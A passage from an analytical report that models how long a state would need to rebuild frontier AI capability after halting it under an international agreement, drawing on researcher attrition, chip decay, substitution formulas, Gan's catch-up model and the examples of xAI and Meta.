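Civilian use also makes disarmament easier to reverse. Ritchie points out that a country with a nuclear power industry can return to nuclear weapons more easily, so the most irreversible disarmament would restrict or eliminate that industry as well. For AI, this would mean giving up the data centres that serve ordinary users. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against dismantling them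 because it would also end the benefits of existing AI.

Ritchie admits that the argument is speculative, since no long-established nuclear power has disarmed. Ritchie also gives no rates of loss, so the argument can't show when weak decline would become strong. In Ritchie's main example, the decline of the American weapons complex in the 1990s, the government responded by spending heavily on repairs. How reversible a decision is depends on how much the state wants to reverse it as well as on what it has left.

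### Reassurance for the state or for its partners

A state may be more willing to give up frontier AI if its ability to develop it decays slowly. It could then change course if a rival cheated, the agreement collapsed or the risks turned out to be smaller than feared. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that governments will probably prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, and may be more likely to violate one that restricts their freedom too much.

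A state's partners in an agreement have good reasons to want its AI capabilities to decline faster. The longer the state would need to resume frontier work, the more time they would have to notice and respond. If it could resume within weeks, they might keep their own programmes ready in case it did, and everyone would have less warning.

Exit terms affect this balance as much as the limits themselves. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to challenge the members, who would need time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

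A state's ability to build frontier AI would probably decay faster under an agreement with no end date than under one with a fixed end date. Finke warns that if developers expect the limits to end on a fixed date, they can use the preceding months to prepare. They would also have more reason to maintain their archives and keep their researchers while the limits last.

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to preserve the chips while giving partners more control over them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or members could put important clusters in third countries. Under any of these arrangements, a state might lose access to its chips in a day, even if the chips themselves would last for 20 years.

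No similar switch exists for know-how, but partners could at least see where former frontier researchers worked. The agreement would need some of them as inspectors to review training code and test models. That work would keep their judgement in use under the partners' supervision, though they would no longer train large models themselves.

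## How the remaining inputs combine into a time to return

Five years after giving up frontier AI, a state might still have nearly all its files, 62% of its chips and a third of its researchers. How long it would take to return depends on how far a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. If spare chips can partly replace missing researchers, the state may return fairly quickly; otherwise it has to wait until it has enough researchers again.

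### Two ways to combine people and chips

Let L be the share of its researchers that the state still has, and K the share of its computing power. If neither can replace the other, the scarcer one limits the work, and the speed of research compared with its old level is

speed = min(L, K)

With a third of its researchers, the state would work at a third of its old speed even if every chip were running. If it rebuilt all its inputs at the same time, the slowest would set the reconstitution time:

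T = max(T_people, T_chips, T_data) + T_training

Here T_people is the number of months it takes to reassemble the researchers, and the terms for the other inputs are defined the same way. A state that needed 20 months to reassemble its researchers would return no sooner if it got its chips in 4 months instead of 10.

If people and chips can partly replace each other, a weighted product is a better description:

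speed = L^a · K^(1−a)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much researchers matter compared with chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to get such weights from company budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts spending between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from each. At that point, an input that takes a third of the budget has a weight of a third.

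Cottier and colleagues found that research staff make up roughly a third of development costs, while the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest a little over a quarter. With a = 1/3, losing 10% of the researchers slows research by 3.5%, and losing 10% of the chips slows it by 6.8%.

Company budgets show how much each input matters near the mix a company has chosen. They are a weaker guide for a state that has lost nine-tenths of its researchers, because no company has run a frontier laboratory with that mix.

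### How far compute can replace researchers

Both rules are special cases of one formula:

speed = [a·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The formula approaches the minimum as σ approaches 0 and the weighted product as σ approaches 1. If σ is above 1, the state could do some research with only one of the inputs. At σ = 2.58 and a = 1/3, for example, chips without any researchers would still deliver about half the old speed.

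That value comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over this period compared with researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly the companies responded by using more computing per employee:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

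K is now the amount of research computing, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of computing. The estimate of 2.58 means that when computing became 1% cheaper relative to pay, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee.

But the result reverses if researchers need experiments of a certain size. As frontier models grow, an experiment large enough to be informative takes more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version of the model that replaces raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company has enough computing to run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

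| Data used | σ with raw computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The choice between columns matters more than the choice of data, although the different computing prices do push the raw-computing estimate below 1.

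The data aren't good enough to show which column is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so comparing companies or years reveals little. The assumption also conflicts with Denain and Wu's later figures, in which OpenAI used less than a tenth of its 2024 research computing for final training runs. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources.

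Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much computing limits frontier research.

Developers with few chips offer a rougher test. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that talent and imitation probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. Companies with more computing can test more ideas and can usually outbid rivals for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. But Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited, and Chinese developers have stayed within months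 of the frontier despite the gap.

The number of useful experiments a returning state can run depends on the level of AI it wants to reach. If it wants only its old level, its experiments can stay the same size, and the number it can run falls only as fast as its chips fail. If it wants to match a frontier whose training runs grow fivefold a year, and its experiments must grow at the same rate, chips that could run 100 useful experiments when it stopped could run only four after two years.

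### A hypothetical state after one, five and ten years

Suppose a state stops with 1,000 frontier researchers and chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It loses researchers either slowly, at the 2.3% a year seen among Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, or fast, at an assumed 20% a year. Its chips fail at 9% a year, the high estimate from the Llama 3 run, and it buys no new ones. The table shows the percentage of each input that remains.

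| Input | After one year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, slow loss | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Researchers, fast loss | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| Working chips | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Share of the world's chips, if the world stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Share of the world's chips, if annual sales stay level | 56% | 15% | 5% |

Chips are counted by the number still working if the target is fixed, and by the state's share of the world total if the target is moving. The next table combines each chip figure with the researchers who remain, using a = 1/3 for the weighted product and 2.6-fold growth for the moving target.

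| Target and loss of researchers | Rule | Scarcer input | Speed after one year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, slow loss | Minimum | Chips | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Fixed, slow loss | Weighted product | Chips | 93% | 70% | 49% |
| Fixed, fast loss | Minimum | Researchers | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| Fixed, fast loss | Weighted product | Researchers | 87% | 50% | 25% |
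| Moving, slow loss | Minimum | Chips | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Moving, slow loss | Weighted product | Chips | 49% | 3% | 0.08% |
| Moving, fast loss | Minimum | Chips | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Moving, fast loss | Weighted product | Chips | 46% | 2% | 0.04% |

If the state wants only its old level of capability, chips are the scarcer input under slow loss and researchers under fast loss. But a shortage of chips is much easier to overcome. The state can run the same training on 62% of its chips by taking 60% longer, and it may need less computation than before, because the amount needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. Waiting doesn't make up for missing judgement so easily, so the number of experienced researchers matters most for a fixed target.

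The choice of rule matters most when the state has lost far more of one input than of the other. After ten years of fast loss, it would have 11% of its old speed under the minimum and 25% under the weighted product. Setting the weight a to 1/2 or 1/4 would change the 25% only to 20% or 28%, and strong substitution at σ = 2.58 would also give 28%. So the main uncertainty is whether chips can replace researchers at all, and how easily they can do so matters much less. AI that does research makes this replacement easier. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

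Suppose the state decides to return after five years. Each month it can recruit 30 experienced researchers and install 10,000 chips, and its final training run takes three months (all invented figures). Under fast loss it is short of 672 researchers, who take 22 months to recruit, and 38,000 chips, which take less than 4 months to install. Adding the training run to the longer of these periods gives a reconstitution time of about 25 months. Under slow loss it is short of only 110 researchers, and both inputs are ready within 4 months, so the reconstitution time is about 7 months.

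The 18-month difference comes entirely from people. It would shrink if the state could start useful work before its last researcher arrived, as it probably could, and grow if experienced researchers were no longer available at any price.

For a moving target, chips are the scarcer input at every date in the table, even if researchers leave at 20% a year. If chip sales stayed level, the decline would be slower, but chips would still be scarcer. To regain its old share of the world's computing after five years, the state would need the equivalent of about 410,000 H100s if sales stayed level, and about 12 million if the world stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The ten-year figures at that growth rate are not credible, because they imply that the world's stock grows 14,000-fold.

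The comparison also assumes that a frontier laboratory needs no more people than it did when the state stopped. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If frontier work required that many more people, the 98% of its researchers that the state still had after one year would meet only 33–49% of the requirement, about as bad as its position on chips. However, much of the new staff probably works on products and sales.

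### Gan's model of a follower

A state that has fallen behind also learns from whoever is ahead. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this learning in *Agreements Have a Clock* to find out how long a country that paused its AI development would stay ahead of a rival that secretly carried on.

The model measures capability on an index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Let F be the leader's capability and B the follower's. The follower's progress per month is

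dB/dt = r + δ·(F − B)

where r is the progress it makes through its own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and stops when the follower draws level. Own research doubles in speed every year at a given level of capability, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing doubles the pace. It also speeds up as the follower's models improve, since better models are more useful in research.

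If the leader halts and r stays constant, the gap G shrinks by r + δG a month. Solving for the time at which it reaches zero gives

catch-up time = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG₀/r)

where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts. The catch-up time is longer than the follower's lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A follower that had been keeping pace six months behind would take more than six months to draw level with a halted leader, because diffusion would fade as it got closer and leave its own slower research to finish the job.

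In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both numbers as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose r and δ to fit them. The resulting δ is 0.106, so diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same date and capability.

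Next, both countries pause while their computing power continues to grow. Neither country's capability changes, but the follower could catch up faster if it broke the agreement. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. These model results are only illustrative, since Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any country's capabilities.

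They also depend heavily on how much the follower relies on diffusion. The table shows how long a follower six months behind would need if it broke the agreement at different points in the pause.

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
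| 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None, with just enough research to keep pace | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with as much computing as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The length of the race matters much less. When Gan doubled the time a leader would need to go from 0 to 1 on the index, the catch-up time after two years rose only from 5.74 to 5.80 months.

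The catch-up time is also the time the leader has to detect a breach and respond. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a secret programme would be in time at the start of the pause but too late after a year. Given the costs and benefits Gan assigns to each country, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring only while the catch-up time was at least 6.9 months. It stays at or above that level until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend both countries' willingness to pay to month 31.8.

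The catch-up time falls only because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A state with a fixed stock of chips would need more than 12 months to catch up from the start, and that time would not fall. If 9% of its chips failed each year, the catch-up time would slowly rise. After ten years, 39% of the chips would be left, and the state's own research would run at 62% of its old speed, assuming research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power.

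The model does not account separately for researchers or their know-how. Gan assumes that a follower could resume at full speed the day it decided to, so the model could badly underestimate how long a state would take to catch up if its research teams had dispersed.

### A state with no research of its own

Now suppose the state does no research at all and only picks up what diffuses from a leader that keeps moving. With r = 0 and a leader advancing at a constant speed v, the gap changes by

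dG/dt = v − δG

The leader adds v to the gap each month, and diffusion removes the share δ. The gap stops changing when the two are equal, at G = v/δ. To express this as a lag in time, divide by the leader's speed:

lag = (v/δ)/v = 1/δ

With δ at 0.106 a month, the lag settles at about 9.4 months however fast the leader is moving, because the leader's speed cancels out.

A state that stopped its research while at the frontier would be 6.8 months behind after one year and 8.7 months behind after two, and would fall very little further behind after that. Doing research at 13% of the leader's speed would help only slightly, shortening the eventual lag to 8.2 months. If the leader halted, a state doing no research would close half of the remaining gap every six and a half months but would never quite catch up.

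If the leader accelerates, the gap in capability can grow even while the state's lag in time stays steady. Suppose the leader's speed doubles every year. By the same equation, the state's lag would settle at about 7.5 months, but the gap in capability would double every year because the leader would make twice as much progress in 7.5 months as it did a year earlier.

A lag of 9.4 months is within the 3–10 months that various comparisons find for open-weight models. This is weak support for the model, because open-weight developers do a lot of their own research. The rate of diffusion also changes over time. SemiAnalysis finds that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model has halved with each new generation of technology. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, while the median leader since then has stayed at the top for about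 seven weeks. The lag would fall to 4.7 months if δ doubled, and rise to 19 months if developers became more secretive and δ halved.

The larger problem is that the equation lets a state absorb new methods without any people or chips. In practice, somebody has to read the papers, work out which claims are true, adapt the code and run it.

Epoch AI describes how much effort catching up takes, even for capable teams. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold2 within seven months of its release, and several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. But a developer that learned every detail of a rival's model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival moved further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai, which have plenty to copy, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

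Training on a stronger model's output may reduce the computation needed several-fold, but this also has limits. Epoch AI compares versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 reasoning model. On a difficult science test, the version with 32 billion weights scored 62%, close to R1's 72%, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 34%. A state with only enough chips for small models would therefore gain much less from the same answers. The leading companies could also restrict their strongest models to selected customers.

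One way to correct the equation is to assume that δ falls in proportion to the number of researchers a state has left. After five years of fast loss, the hypothetical state would have 33% of its researchers, and its lag would be moving toward 29 months instead of 9.4. After ten years, with 11% left, its lag would be moving toward more than seven years. Nobody has tested this assumption, but something like it must hold when very few researchers are left, because a state with no researchers or chips would fall another month behind every month.

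Downloading a finished open-weight model takes much less skill than reproducing one. The 9.4 months is therefore a better estimate of how far behind the frontier the state's available AI would be than of how soon the state could build a frontier model itself.

### How long newcomers took

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how long it takes to build a frontier programme from nothing with ample money. It began in March 2023 and hired experienced researchers from Google and other developers. Fortune (2024) reported that by early September 2024 xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online in Tennessee, which Musk said took 122 days. xAI then doubled the number of chips and released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, according to TIME reporter Booth (2025).

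Meta more closely resembles a state that returns with most of its inputs intact. It already had chips, data and engineers, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed. In June 2025 it announced a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, just after buying a $14.3 billion stake in his company, Scale AI. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had rebuilt its model designs, training methods and data selection over nine months.

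| Developer | Event | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Company founded | March 2023 | 0 |
| xAI | 100,000 H100s online | September 2024 | 18 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 23 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 28 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 41 |
| Meta | New laboratory announced | June 2025 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 10 |
| Meta | Further models | August 2026 | 14 |

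How close xAI and Meta came to the frontier is debatable. xAI called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely followed index, and just below Anthropic's Fable 5. But OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models, and a fund manager told Axios that neither xAI nor Meta had caught up. A Meta employee said the company still felt behind.

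These dates are broadly consistent with the worked example. The fast-loss state needed about 25 months after five years away, and xAI took 23–28 months to release Grok 3 and Grok 4. The slow-loss state needed about 7 months, and Meta took 10. The match is partly luck, since the example used invented rates of hiring and chip installation. xAI and Meta were also catching up to a frontier that kept advancing, which should have taken longer, but they had far more money than most states would spend.

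xAI and Meta both drew closer to leaders who were still advancing. In Gan's model, diffusion alone could not have achieved this, because a follower that does no research stays about 9 months behind. So both companies must have done a good deal of effective research themselves, and they hired the people and bought the chips to do it.

xAI's experience also suggests that chips can replace some know-how, but at a high price. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so xAI may have used computing to make up for a younger team's weaker methods. A state with little computing could not do the same.

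Both developers succeeded, so their times look shorter than a typical newcomer should expect. 01.AI also set out to build frontier models, and Europeans once hoped Aleph Alpha would, but both companies withdrew. Even Meta, with all its resources, needed a second attempt after Llama 4.

xAI and Meta also had advantages that a returning state might lack. They could buy the latest Nvidia chips, and they could hire people who had recently trained frontier models elsewhere. If a state had stopped alone, foreign laboratories would still employ such people, although their governments might not let them leave. If all the leading states had stopped together for ten years, the frontier would have stayed roughly where it was, but no one could hire a team with recent experience of training a frontier model, because none would exist.
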